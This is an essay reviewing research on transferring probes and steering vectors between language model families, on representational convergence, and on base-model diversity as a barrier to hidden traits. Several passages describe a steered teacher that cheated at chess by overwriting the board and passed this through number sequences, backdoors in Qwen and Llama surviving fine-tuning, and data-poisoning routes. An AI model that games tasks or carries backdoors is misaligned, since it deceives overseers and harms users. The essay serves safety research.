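These experiments all use related models. Sadeghi and Becker (November 2026) moved directions between every pair of Llama-3.1-8B (layer 14 of 32), Qwen3.5-9B (layer 14 of 32) and Gemma-3-12B (layer 21 of 48). They also tested whether probes and steering vectors transfer equally well.

The best probe and the best steering vector usually differ even within one model. Suppose the activations for true and false statements differ on average by (2, 1). Among statements of the same kind, the first number has a variance of 16, the second has a variance of 1, and the two vary independently. Dividing each difference by its variance gives the best probe, (0.125, 1), which gives little weight to the first number because it is so noisy. The usual steering vector is the plain difference, (2, 1). In general, the best probe is Σ⁻¹Δμ and the usual steering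 vector is Δμ, where Δμ is the average difference and Σ is the covariance within each class.

Sadeghi and Becker tested a series of directions between these two, setting the strength of each so that they all disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. The best steering directions were closer to Δμ than the best probes were in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. For truthfulness at the main layer, the best probe had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of Δμ. In Gemma, Δμ was nearly useless as a probe for either concept but still changed the model's behaviour.

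They then moved both kinds of direction, using a separate rule for each kind. The table shows how well each moved direction performed in the target model, as a share of the performance of the target's own probe or vector. For probes, performance is measured above chance.

| Source and target | Truthfulness probe | Truthfulness steering | Sentiment probe | Sentiment steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
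| Llama to Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama to Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen to Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen to Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

Using the wrong rule could remove most of the effect. Probes moved into Gemma with the steering rule kept at most 17% of their performance, and steering vectors moved out of Gemma with the probe rule kept at most 7% of their effect.

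Directions for both concepts clearly transfer between model families, but the advantage of probes is less certain than the table suggests. Probe accuracy is close to its maximum, which makes losses look small. On a scale without this ceiling, probes kept 65% to 79% and did better than steering in nine of the twelve cases instead of eleven. By the criteria Sadeghi and Becker fixed in advance, nine of the twelve were inconclusive. The cases are not independent, since they involve only three models. The maps also fitted the test texts much less well than the neutral text, so better maps might recover some of the lost steering.

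The two sentiment vectors moved into Gemma had about 70% of the effect of Gemma's own vector, even though they were also no closer to it than vectors built from randomly assigned labels. Two directions can therefore have similar effects without being similar, so cosine similarity alone would not have revealed this transfer.

A third concept, willingness to admit not knowing an answer, comes closer to a trait. Sadeghi and Becker built vectors that increase this willingness and tested them on questions that a model had answered wrongly and inconsistently. A model's own vector turned an additional 18% to 44% of these answers into admissions of not knowing. Vectors from another model family achieved 30% to 79% of that gain, while transferred probes kept 89% to 96% of their performance.

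### Agreement up to a rotation

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, also published in November, asked how simple a map between families can be. They compared directions defined by their effect on the output. For each word t, they calculated

v_t = Jᵀu_t

where u_t is the word's vector in the output matrix, with the final normalization included, and J is the average Jacobian from one layer to the last. The vector v_t is the direction at that layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce the word, either immediately or later. Together these vectors form what Murphy and Brostow call the model's J-space.

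The study compared 23 models from five families, with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. The CKA similarity of their J-spaces rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 near the end. With the words shuffled, it was almost zero. The output matrices alone had a similarity of 0.64. Keeping the trained output matrices but randomizing the layers gave 0.57, so much of the agreement comes from the vocabulary and the residual stream, and the trained layers add about 0.21.

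For the steering test, they fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words and used it to move the vectors of 300 other words. A vector that promotes "dog" should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor", so they compared each moved vector's effects on 2,499 other words with those of the target model's own vector. Across 56 combinations of source and target, the average correlation in late layers was 0.72 with a rotation and 0.78 with the best linear map, which is more flexible. The rotation therefore achieved 92% of the linear map's correlation, not 92% of the effect of the target's own vector.

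The same approach worked between text and images. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between the vectors for "elephant" and "dog" in Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, and rotated it into Qwen3-VL-2B, which also processes images. When they added it to one half of a picture showing two dogs, the model's output described an elephant in that half. Across such tests, the output named the new object only in the altered half 92% of the time. Vectors transferred between language models and image classifiers that had never been trained on text had only 20% to 23% of the effect of the target's own vectors.

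Normalization is part of the explanation because it restricts the coordinates a model can use. Without it, a developer could stretch the activations in any direction and undo the change in the next layer's weights, so the angles between vectors would be arbitrary. RMSNorm allows only rotations and uniform rescaling, which preserve angles. However, this restriction applies to each model separately, so it does not explain why two models should have similar angles. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that models learn the same relations between concepts because they learn about the same world, but they do not test this.

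Sadeghi and Becker's results partly support the idea that a rotation is enough. In ten of their twelve cases, a map without stretching moved probes about as well as the full linear map. The exceptions were the two sentiment probes moved into Gemma. Gemma 3 also had somewhat lower J-space similarity than the other families, so a rotation may be a poorer approximation for some families than for others. Sadeghi and Becker did not test a map without stretching for steering.

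The J-space results concern individual words, mostly in base models. They would fit a preference for mentioning elephants well, but a habit such as sycophancy affects whole answers, and no single word represents it.

### Refusal directions and shared safety training

A refusal direction is a direction in a model's activations associated with declining a request. Bello and colleagues found that the refusal directions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B correspond, and that a vector from either model had the same effect in the other model as that model's own vector. Refusal was also among the seven behaviours that Lee and colleagues transferred to Llama3-8B, but their test defined it broadly. For example, on a question about whether there is a God, the answer that the model has no personal beliefs counts as a refusal.

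Researchers may be able to study some effects of safety training on a small model and expect them to apply to a larger one in the same family. But if related models represent refusal in the same way, a weakness in one may also exist in the others, so a developer should not count them as independent safeguards.

These results do not show that shared safety training causes the correspondence. Models of one family also tend to share a tokenizer, an architecture and much of their pretraining data, any of which could produce similar directions. To separate these causes, researchers could give the same safety training to models from different families, and different safety training to copies of one base model.

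The vectors for admitting ignorance provide some indirect evidence about whether refusal directions transfer across families. They transferred between the separately trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, but often lost much of their effect. Declining to answer for lack of knowledge differs from refusing a harmful request, so refusal directions may transfer better or worse. If they follow the same pattern, a probe that detects refusal would be easier to share between families than a vector that changes it.

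## Whether model representations are converging

Steering vectors from one model family work in another only after a fitted translation, and they often lose part of their effect. These losses should shrink with each generation of models if their internal representations are becoming more similar. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data, for different goals and even on different kinds of input are converging on one statistical model of reality. The title refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know real objects only by their shadows, and it treats images and text as two kinds of shadow cast by the same world.

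### Neighbour overlap and CKA

Researchers compare two models by running both on the same inputs and checking whether the vectors relate to one another in the same way in each model. Comparing the vectors number by number would be uninformative because each model's coordinates are arbitrary. To compare a language model with a vision model, researchers give the language model captions and the vision model the matching images.

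Neighbour overlap compares which inputs lie close together. For each of n inputs, let N_A(i) and N_B(i) be the k inputs whose vectors are nearest to that of input i in models A and B. Then

overlap = (1/n) Σ_i |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Suppose, for simplicity, that a language model and a vision model each place five items on a line, and k = 2:

| Item | Position in language model | Position in vision model | Two nearest in language model | Two nearest in vision model | Share in common |
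|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owl | 1 | 2 | hawk, cat | hawk, cat | 1 |
| Hawk | 2 | 3 | owl, cat | owl, plane | 0.5 |
| Cat | 4 | 0 | hawk, owl | owl, hawk | 1 |
| Plane | 8 | 5 | cat, hawk | hawk, owl | 0.5 |
| Car | 15 | 10 | plane, cat | plane, hawk | 0.5 |

The overlap is 0.7, the average of the last column. Two unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average, which is 0.5 here, so 0.7 is only 0.2 above chance.

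Centered kernel alignment (CKA) also takes the sizes of the distances into account. Let X and Y contain the two models' vectors, one row per input, with the average of each column subtracted. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. When every vector is a single number, CKA is just the squared correlation between the two models' numbers. For the five items it is 78²/(130 × 58), or 0.81.

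The two measures can give different results. If the car moves another 100 units away in both models, every item keeps the same two neighbours, so the overlap stays at 0.7. But CKA rises to 0.998, because the gap between the car and everything else now accounts for nearly all the variation.

### The case for convergence

Huh and colleagues compared language models with vision models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, measuring how much each item's 10 nearest neighbours in one model overlapped with those in the other. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models. But the highest score was only 0.16, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance and a maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well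 on many tasks resembled one another more than the weaker ones did.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes of convergence. Training on more tasks leaves fewer representations that are good enough for all of them. If a best representation exists, a larger model is more likely to be able to express it. Neural networks also tend to find simple solutions, which narrows the choice among the many that would fit the data.

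They also describe an idealized case in which convergence would be complete. Consider a model that learns to tell whether two observations a and b occurred close together. Under certain conditions, the best such model gives them vectors whose dot product is

f(a) · f(b) = log( P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ) + constant

If owls and trees appear together four times as often as they would by chance, the logarithm of that ratio is log 4, or about 1.39. If every image matches exactly one caption and vice versa, captions occur together exactly as often as their images do, so a language model and a vision model learn the same dot products.

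Real images and captions do not match one to one, because a photograph can have many captions. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this, and they found that longer, more detailed captions made the representations of vision and language models more similar. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, add that the frequencies may differ between training sets. They also doubt that vectors of a few thousand numbers can reproduce the relations among billions of items.

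Philosophers have objected to the reference to reality. Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that similar activations in two models do not establish what those activations represent. *Reality and Practice* accepts the evidence of convergence but interprets it as a fact about which things occur together in the data. This dispute matters little for moving traits between models, because a translation needs only matching relations, whatever their origin.

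### Larger test sets

A more practical objection is that 1,024 images are too few. In a set that small, a car's nearest neighbour may be the only other vehicle, so two models can agree on it for lack of alternatives. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the pool of possible neighbours to 15 million, and the overlap between one language model and one vision model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a larger set, a vision model may pick a car in the same pose, while a language model picks a caption that names the same make. Pairs of models that processed the same kind of input still scored between 0.35 and 0.62.

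When Koepke and colleagues raised k in proportion to the size of the pool, the overlap between language and vision stayed stable. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently. The upward trend also seems to have levelled off. It did not continue in language models stronger than those in the original study when the researchers ranked them by tests of science, mathematics, knowledge and logic.

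Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that a larger pool with a fixed k is a stricter test, so part of the fall comes from the change of scale. In their own measurements, the size of the fall depended heavily on the pair of models. As they increased the pool from 256 to 16,384 images, the median overlap between language and vision models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, but it hardly changed for copies of Pythia-410M pretrained from different seeds.

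Agreement is much stronger between language models, which are the usual setting for trait transfer. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models from several families detailed descriptions of images. Within each image category, the models ranked the similarities between descriptions in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

### Correcting for chance

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two ways in which larger models can look more alike by chance. The first is through width, because the chance level of CKA grows roughly with d/n, where d is the number of values per vector and n is the number of inputs. In the original experiments, d was up to eight times n. The chance level of neighbour overlap, k/(n − 1), does not depend on width. The second is through depth, because researchers usually compare every layer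 of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers and two 32-layer models have 1,024, so the deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, and recomputed the highest score across layers each time. Let τ be the level that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. An observed score s then becomes

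s_cal = (s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. They applied this to 204 pairs of language and vision models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. They therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models are converging on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall geometry.

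In October 2026, Shi and colleagues showed that the correction can itself remove a real trend. For a single pair of layers, the average CKA after shuffling is

√(R_A · R_B) / (n − 1)

where R, the participation ratio, measures how many directions a layer's vectors spread over. If R is 100 for both layers and n is 1,024, chance gives about 0.10. The threshold τ follows the pair of layers with the highest chance level, which need not be the pair with the highest observed score. Suppose a small model has a best score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20, and a larger one has 0.55 and 0.35. The corrected scores are 0.375 and 0.31, so an increase has become a decrease.

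Shi and colleagues found this pattern in some model families. The figures are correlations between model size and CKA with vision models, using the highest score across layers:

| Language model family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

With the layer fixed in advance, at either the middle or the end of the language model, the corrected trend kept its original direction in all four families. The trend also held for a version of CKA whose chance level is zero for every pair of layers. These results are good evidence that Gröger and colleagues did not rule out global convergence, but they do not establish that it occurs. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contributed only three sizes each, and the trends depend on how researchers prepare the vectors. Huh and colleagues had capped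 extreme values before scaling each vector to length 1. When Shi and colleagues left out the capping, the mid-layer trends for BLOOMZ reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap.

### Shared structure and shared distances

Neighbour overlap is a local measure that disregards the sizes of distances, while CKA is a global measure that depends on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these two differences by using a global measure that disregards the sizes of distances. The measure counts the links shared by two models' minimum spanning trees, each of which is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. After correction for chance, both this measure and neighbour overlap generally rose with model size.

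They then required shared links to have similar lengths, giving each a weight of

w = exp( −|log D_A − log D_B| / τ )

where D_A and D_B are the link's lengths in the two models and τ now sets the tolerance. With τ = 0.1, a link that is 10% longer in one model counts for 0.39. At this setting, neighbour overlap kept 39% of its original value and the tree measure 35%. Stricter settings also flattened the growth with model size. You and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart they are.

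The part of this conclusion about global structure is doubtful. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links that two models' trees shared. The tree measure therefore mostly captures the same thing as neighbour overlap with k = 1.

Bangachev and colleagues suggest that representations agree because different models pick out the same attributes in an input. Each model would represent the input as a sum of directions for its attributes, so a picture of an owl might combine "bird", "night" and "tree", but the directions and their strengths would differ between models. To test this, they trained sparse autoencoders on 24 text, image and mixed models and compared the resulting features. Neighbour overlap was usually higher for the features than for the original vectors, especially between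 models of different kinds. Language models and text embedding models also agreed more on common words than on rare ones, which suggests that translations between them will be less accurate for rare concepts.

### Untrained models

Shuffling the inputs tests whether two models are related, but not whether the relation comes from training. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, measured the similarity of 14 language models from eight families, both with random weights and after training, using their activations at the last token of 800 reasoning problems. The average CKA was 0.864 with random weights and 0.612 after training. Neighbour overlap with k = 5 was also lower after training, at 0.435 compared with 0.592.

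Chance cannot explain the second result, since unrelated models would have a neighbour overlap of about 0.006. More likely, an untrained transformer already preserves much about its input. Random embeddings give different tokens almost unrelated vectors, so two problems get similar vectors mainly if they share many tokens in similar positions. This would hold for any random weights, so untrained models would agree with each other. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from their common architecture and that training drives them apart.

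The first part of that conclusion is better supported than the second. Usama and Chang also report an average CKA of 0.897 for the trained models on hard problems and 0.830 on easy ones, which is close to the untrained score. Each group had only about 200 problems, and smaller samples raise the CKA expected by chance, so these figures may not be comparable with 0.612. Training also had the opposite effect in Murphy and Brostow's J-space comparison, although their randomized models kept the trained output matrices.

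A high CKA does not show that two models have learned the same things, whether training raises or lowers the score. Untrained models have no skills or preferences to transfer, and they still score 0.864. The mismatch between agreement and leakage in Okatan and colleagues' experiment suggests that CKA is also a poor guide to whether a particular trait will transfer between models.

### What convergence would change

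Even if two models' representations converged completely, the models could still use different coordinates. Rotating all of a model's vectors preserves their neighbours and dot products, so a model and its rotated copy have a neighbour overlap of 1 and a CKA of 1. An adapter or steering vector from the first would still fail in the second unless it was mapped into the second's coordinates.

Convergence could still make the translation simpler. If two models of equal width have representations X and Y with the same dot products between all inputs, so that XXᵀ = YYᵀ, then Y = XQ for some rotation Q. If their CKA is 1, X and Y may also differ by one overall scale factor. A rotation has about half as many free parameters as a general linear map of the same size, so it should need less data to fit.

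Two models can agree on which items are nearest neighbours, but this does not guarantee that a linear map can translate one model's representations into the other's. For example, squaring the positions 1, 2, 4 and 8 gives 1, 4, 16 and 64. Every item keeps its nearest neighbour, but no linear map, even with a constant shift, turns the first list into the second. The evidence for convergence is therefore strongest for neighbour agreement, the kind of similarity that helps linear translation least.

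Language models may already be similar enough that this matters little, since mini-vec2vec and Murphy and Brostow's method both worked well with maps close to a rotation. But steering vectors for truthfulness lost much of their effect in Sadeghi and Becker's tests, so high overall similarity does not rule out large losses in a particular direction.

To find out whether the barrier is falling, researchers would need to fit maps between models from different developers for each of several years, with similar model sizes and the same amount of text. If convergence is making translation easier, four things should happen over the years:

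- The maps should become more accurate on new text.
- They should need less text to reach a given accuracy.
- A rotation should come closer to the best linear map.
- Transferred steering vectors should keep more of their effect, measured against the target model's own.

The same measurements on untrained models would show how much of any improvement comes from more similar architectures.

The nearest evidence comes from Bangachev and colleagues, who related the neighbour overlap of 435 pairs of representations to the properties of the models. Overlap was higher in pairs whose older model was more recent, and it increased with the amount of data used to train the model with less training data. This is consistent with convergence over time, but neighbour overlap does not measure how accurately one model's representations can be mapped to another's. The models had at most 4 billion parameters,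 and only some of the pairs consisted of two language models. Sadeghi and Becker's experiment cannot show a trend because it included only one model from each family.

### Tokenizers and architectures

Similar representations would not make tokenizers compatible. Developers choose a tokenizer before training begins, so the three causes of convergence that Huh and colleagues propose do not affect it. Even if two models arranged every concept identically, distilling token probabilities from one to the other would still require a method for matching their tokens.

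Whether tokenizers are becoming more alike is a separate question, and it can't be settled by comparing vocabulary sizes. A trend would show up in the share of vocabulary entries and token boundaries that each year's new tokenizers have in common, measured on the same text. Yang, Sreenivas and colleagues measured these overlaps for only a few tokenizers at one time, so their results can't show a trend. For some pairs, such as Qwen and Llama, the boundaries already agree almost everywhere, so agreement can't increase much.

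Huh and colleagues state that AI systems are becoming more homogeneous in architecture, but they give no figures. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which broadly supports this. However, transferring a weight update requires a much closer match, and recent releases have not always brought one. Within the Qwen family, the change from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B reduced compatibility by leaving parts of an old adapter without a counterpart.

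## Base-model diversity as a limit on the spread of unwanted traits

Because some hidden traits transfer poorly between base models, developers could vary their base models to limit the spread of those traits. Someone training a student on machine-written text could pick a teacher with a different base. A company that runs several models side by side could pretrain each one from its own random seed.

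Okatan and colleagues recommend separate seeds for safety-critical systems such as aircraft, where several suppliers may provide similar models for perception and guidance. They also advise developers to check whether a new model represents a trait along the same direction as existing models, and to penalize such agreement during training if they can inspect the teacher. In their experiment, the penalty reduced leakage only from 0.236 to 0.212. Other experiments support only a milder claim about seeds, that a different base reduces subliminal transfer without stopping it.

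The idea of using a teacher with a different base comes from the early failures to pass a trait between base models. The traits at risk of spreading include cheating as well as favourite animals. In one *Beyond Owls* experiment, a steering vector made a Qwen teacher cheat at a chess task that it could win only by hacking the game, for example by overwriting the board. Students with the same base then learned from the teacher's probabilities on number sequences alone. They hacked the game in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model and at most 7% for students of teachers that had not been steered to cheat.

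### What diversity would cost

Changing the teacher is easy if another good one is available, and much distillation already uses a teacher and student with different base models. A large model and a small one cannot share weights, so when Google distils a small Gemma 3 model from a larger teacher, the two have different bases. The model at risk of picking up unwanted traits is one that learns from text written by a fine-tuned copy of itself. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) traced the ancestry of 15 model families and found this kind of self-training in several, including Llama 3.1 405B. A developer who switched to an outside teacher would have to give up self-training and might face a licence that restricts the use of the teacher's output.

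Using separate seeds takes far more computation because each seed requires its own pretraining run. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. If each of 10,000 number sequences contains 100 tokens, one pass of fine-tuning on them processes a million tokens. Pretraining a second base model of the same size on as much data as Llama 3 8B would therefore take about 15 million times as much computation as that pass.

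A cheaper defence keeps the same base and changes how the student trains. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty for moving away from the base model's predictions:

L = L_text + λ(t) · KL(p_base ‖ p_student)

L_text is the ordinary next-token loss. The weight λ is 1 during the first pass through the data and then falls steadily to zero over the next two. The developer can use the method without knowing which trait the teacher has.

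A test of the penalty on five models used worked mathematics solutions from teacher models that preferred a particular animal. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the average probability of naming the animal by 3.3 percentage points, and the penalty cut this increase to 0.9 points. Mathematics scores rose by 22.2 points with the penalty and 23.0 without it. The penalty worked less well on some models. Llama-3-8B lost 7.3 points of its gain in mathematics, and Gemma-3-4B still acquired a noticeable preference. Even so, a developer worried about one training run would probably try the penalty before paying for a new base model.

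### How concentrated the base models are

Diversity helps only if developers use different bases, and open-weight development has become more concentrated. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open models on Hugging Face. Mistral's models were the base for 57% of new derivatives in December 2023. Llama's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and fell to 11% by February 2026. Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026.

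These percentages depend on what counts as a derivative. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts any model that starts from another model's weights, including merged models and quantized copies, which store the weights with less precision. It does not count models that share only an architecture or code. Lambert and Brand rely on a tag in which uploaders name the base model. They exclude derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies repackaged to run on personal computers.

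Quantized copies can make up much of a model's family tree. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) describes an IBM Granite model with 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct descendants, 13 were quantized copies and only five were fine-tuned. A quantized copy should keep nearly all of the original's traits, so a count that omits these copies understates how widely a trait has spread.

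The shares also refer to families, not individual bases. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B both count towards Qwen's 69%, although they come from separate pretraining runs.

### The chance that teacher and student share a base

Suppose, with invented figures, that derivatives split 40%, 25%, 15%, 10% and 10% among five bases. The chance that two derivatives picked at random share a base is the sum of the squared shares:

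0.40² + 0.25² + 0.15² + 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.265

That is 26.5%, of which the largest base alone contributes 16 points. Five equally popular bases would give 20%.

The same formula shows why the difference between a family and a base matters. If all Qwen derivatives had one base, a 69% share would give a 48% chance that two random derivatives were both built on it. If they were spread evenly over ten Qwen bases, the chance that two random derivatives shared a Qwen base would be about 5%. The published shares do not show which figure is closer to the truth.

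Real training sets also often contain text from several models. If five teachers are picked at random using the invented shares, the chance that at least one has the same base model as the student rises to 72%. That teacher might have written only a fifth of the text, which should weaken its influence. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method by Narang and colleagues for a similar situation, where a developer has several datasets for one task and only a minority carry a hidden trait. The method uses agreement across the datasets to keep the trait out of the model's answers.

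### Undeclared bases

To avoid a shared base, a developer must know which base each model has. Hugging Face does not require uploaders to name a model's base and does not check the names they give. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites Horwitz and colleagues, who found that more than 60% of the models on the site have no documented parent. Some of these were presumably trained from scratch, so the share of undeclared derivatives must be lower.

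Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) examined 317,133 language models in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* and found that more than half had no record of whether they were made by fine-tuning, merging, quantization or some other method. Predicting the missing labels from configuration files and tags increased the number of traceable chains of descent from 31,795 to 131,788.

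Comparing weights is a better test of descent. Fine-tuning changes a base model's weights only slightly, so weights sampled from the same positions in parent and child form nearly parallel vectors. When Bin Adil and Aamir compared a quantized copy of Mistral-7B with its original, the cosine similarity was 0.998, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. Their tool downloads 100 to 300 megabytes per model instead of about 15 gigabytes. It identified the right parent for all 13 derivatives in a small benchmark and made no false matches. However, it cannot detect distillation, which copies no weights, or examine closed models.

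Developers have sometimes released a model under a new name without crediting its source. Bin Adil and Aamir give Llama3-V as an example, which turned out in 2024 to be largely a copy of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. They also describe an unresolved dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE. An anonymous group reported that the pattern of weight sizes across Pangu's layers had a correlation of 0.927 with that of Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied that Pangu was derived from Qwen.

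Outsiders can judge whether closed models share an origin only from their behaviour. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. For two Llama models known to be related, the figure was 97%. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the Google and Writer models. Such close agreement suggests a common origin but does not prove one, because an error in the leaderboard's data could also produce it.

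### Disclosure under the EU AI Act

The European Union now requires some of the missing records. Since August 2025, its AI Act has obliged companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market to publish a summary of their training content, and open-weight models are not exempt. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. Two entries bear directly on base-model diversity:

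- If the model is a modified version of another general-purpose model, the company must name that model and its version.
- If the company trained the model on output that it had another AI model generate, including for distillation or AI feedback, it must name the generating model if that model is on the market, and otherwise describe it.

In August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Swiss National AI Institute (2026) has completed the form for its model Apertus 1.5.

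The requirements leave several gaps. They cover a modified model only if the change is large enough that the company making it legally becomes the provider of a new model, so many small fine-tuned versions are probably exempt. Companies do not have to list models they used only to clean or enrich data. Synthetic text in a public dataset counts as part of that dataset, and the company does not have to name the model that generated it.

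This last gap matters because a teacher model can be several steps removed from its student. Hong and colleagues found that the developers of OLMo 3 had avoided using Llama models directly because of Llama's licence. But OLMo 3's training data included a public dataset that drew on another dataset, whose prompts Llama 3.1 had rewritten. They traced 163 models among OLMo 3's ancestors and related components, and recommend that disclosure rules also cover these indirect sources.

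### Traits that different bases have in common

Even with complete records, a different base would not stop a trait that the text states or implies, because such traits pass between model families in ordinary training. For example, Hong and colleagues report that an early version of Claude 4 repeated false statements that Claude 3 had made up, because Anthropic had unintentionally collected Claude 3's output from the web. The new model could learn these statements from the text alone.

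Students with different base models can also acquire the same trait from a shared teacher, and varying the base models does not vary the teachers. OpenAI was the most common source of upstream models and data across the 15 families that Hong and colleagues studied. Developers of every family except Mistral 7B used some closed models.

Models from different developers make many of the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Chance is a low baseline, because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others. But in a larger set of 349 models, models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often than others, and more accurate models agreed more even after allowing for these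 factors. That fits the evidence that models' representations are becoming more similar.

Later studies measured what this means for people who consult several models. If k models have an average error correlation of ρ, together they provide about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten models as judges of other models' answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Applying the formula to all three gives:

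| Study | Models | Average error correlation | Equivalent number of independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

In Kohli's main test, a majority vote of the nine models was right 72% of the time, no better than the best single model. Independent models with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. Differences in difficulty between questions explained only a small part of the shortfall. Hossain and colleagues found even stronger dependence among the most accurate judges, including judges from different companies.

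Models can make correlated errors without one having passed a flaw to another. They could have learned the same mistake from similar web text, or they could share an interpretation of the question that differs from the human majority's. Correlated errors still weaken the case for base-model diversity, because a student may already have the flaw that its developer hoped to avoid by changing the teacher. A checking model with a different base may also miss the same problems as the model it checks.

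### Why a partial barrier can still help

Using a different base model can still help despite these objections. Developers can try to filter out traits that are visible in the text, but filters cannot find a preference hidden in number sequences, and changing the base weakens this kind of trait most. Combining a filter with a different base would block more routes of transfer than using either alone.

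A difference in base models is a less dependable barrier when the student trains on soft labels, which can transfer a preference between different base models as strongly as between copies of the same one. Methods that work across tokenizers make soft labels usable between more model families, so a developer who wants to rely on this barrier should train the student on the teacher's filtered text instead.

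Diversity gives stronger protection against flaws that models inherit through their weights. Hong and colleagues cite work in which backdoors planted in Qwen and Llama models survived fine-tuning. With the invented shares above, a backdoor in the most popular base could reach 40% of all derivatives without any distillation, but models with other bases would not inherit it. The same concentration makes an attack through training data more rewarding, because an attacker could generate the data with a model built on the most popular base and expect the strongest effect on 40% of possible students.

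### Safety repairs that no longer transfer

Incompatible models are also harder to repair. A LoRA adapter that fixes a weakness in one model may work on many derivatives of the same base, although its effect can weaken in those that have had much further training. It usually won't help models with another base. With the invented shares, a repair made for the largest base would reach at most 40% of derivatives, and repairs for the two largest would reach at most 65%. Covering all derivatives would take five repairs, each with its own tests.

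Monitoring tools may be easier to share between models than tools that correct a problem, since translated probes usually kept more of their performance than translated steering vectors in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments. Their tests did not include a safety repair, so the losses could be larger or smaller for a vector that restores refusals. Each new pair of models also needs its own translation.

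Developers can share fixes more widely as training data. A set of examples that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests is text, so developers can use it with any base model. Each developer still has to train on the examples and check the result, because models may respond differently to them.

The two forms of the proposal differ in how much they interfere with repairs. If a company pretrains every deployed model from a separate seed, it can no longer reuse adapters across models and has to translate probes and steering vectors. If it changes only the teacher, its deployed models can keep one base and share repairs, and hidden traits in the teacher's text have less effect on them. However, any flaw in that shared base could still affect all of them.
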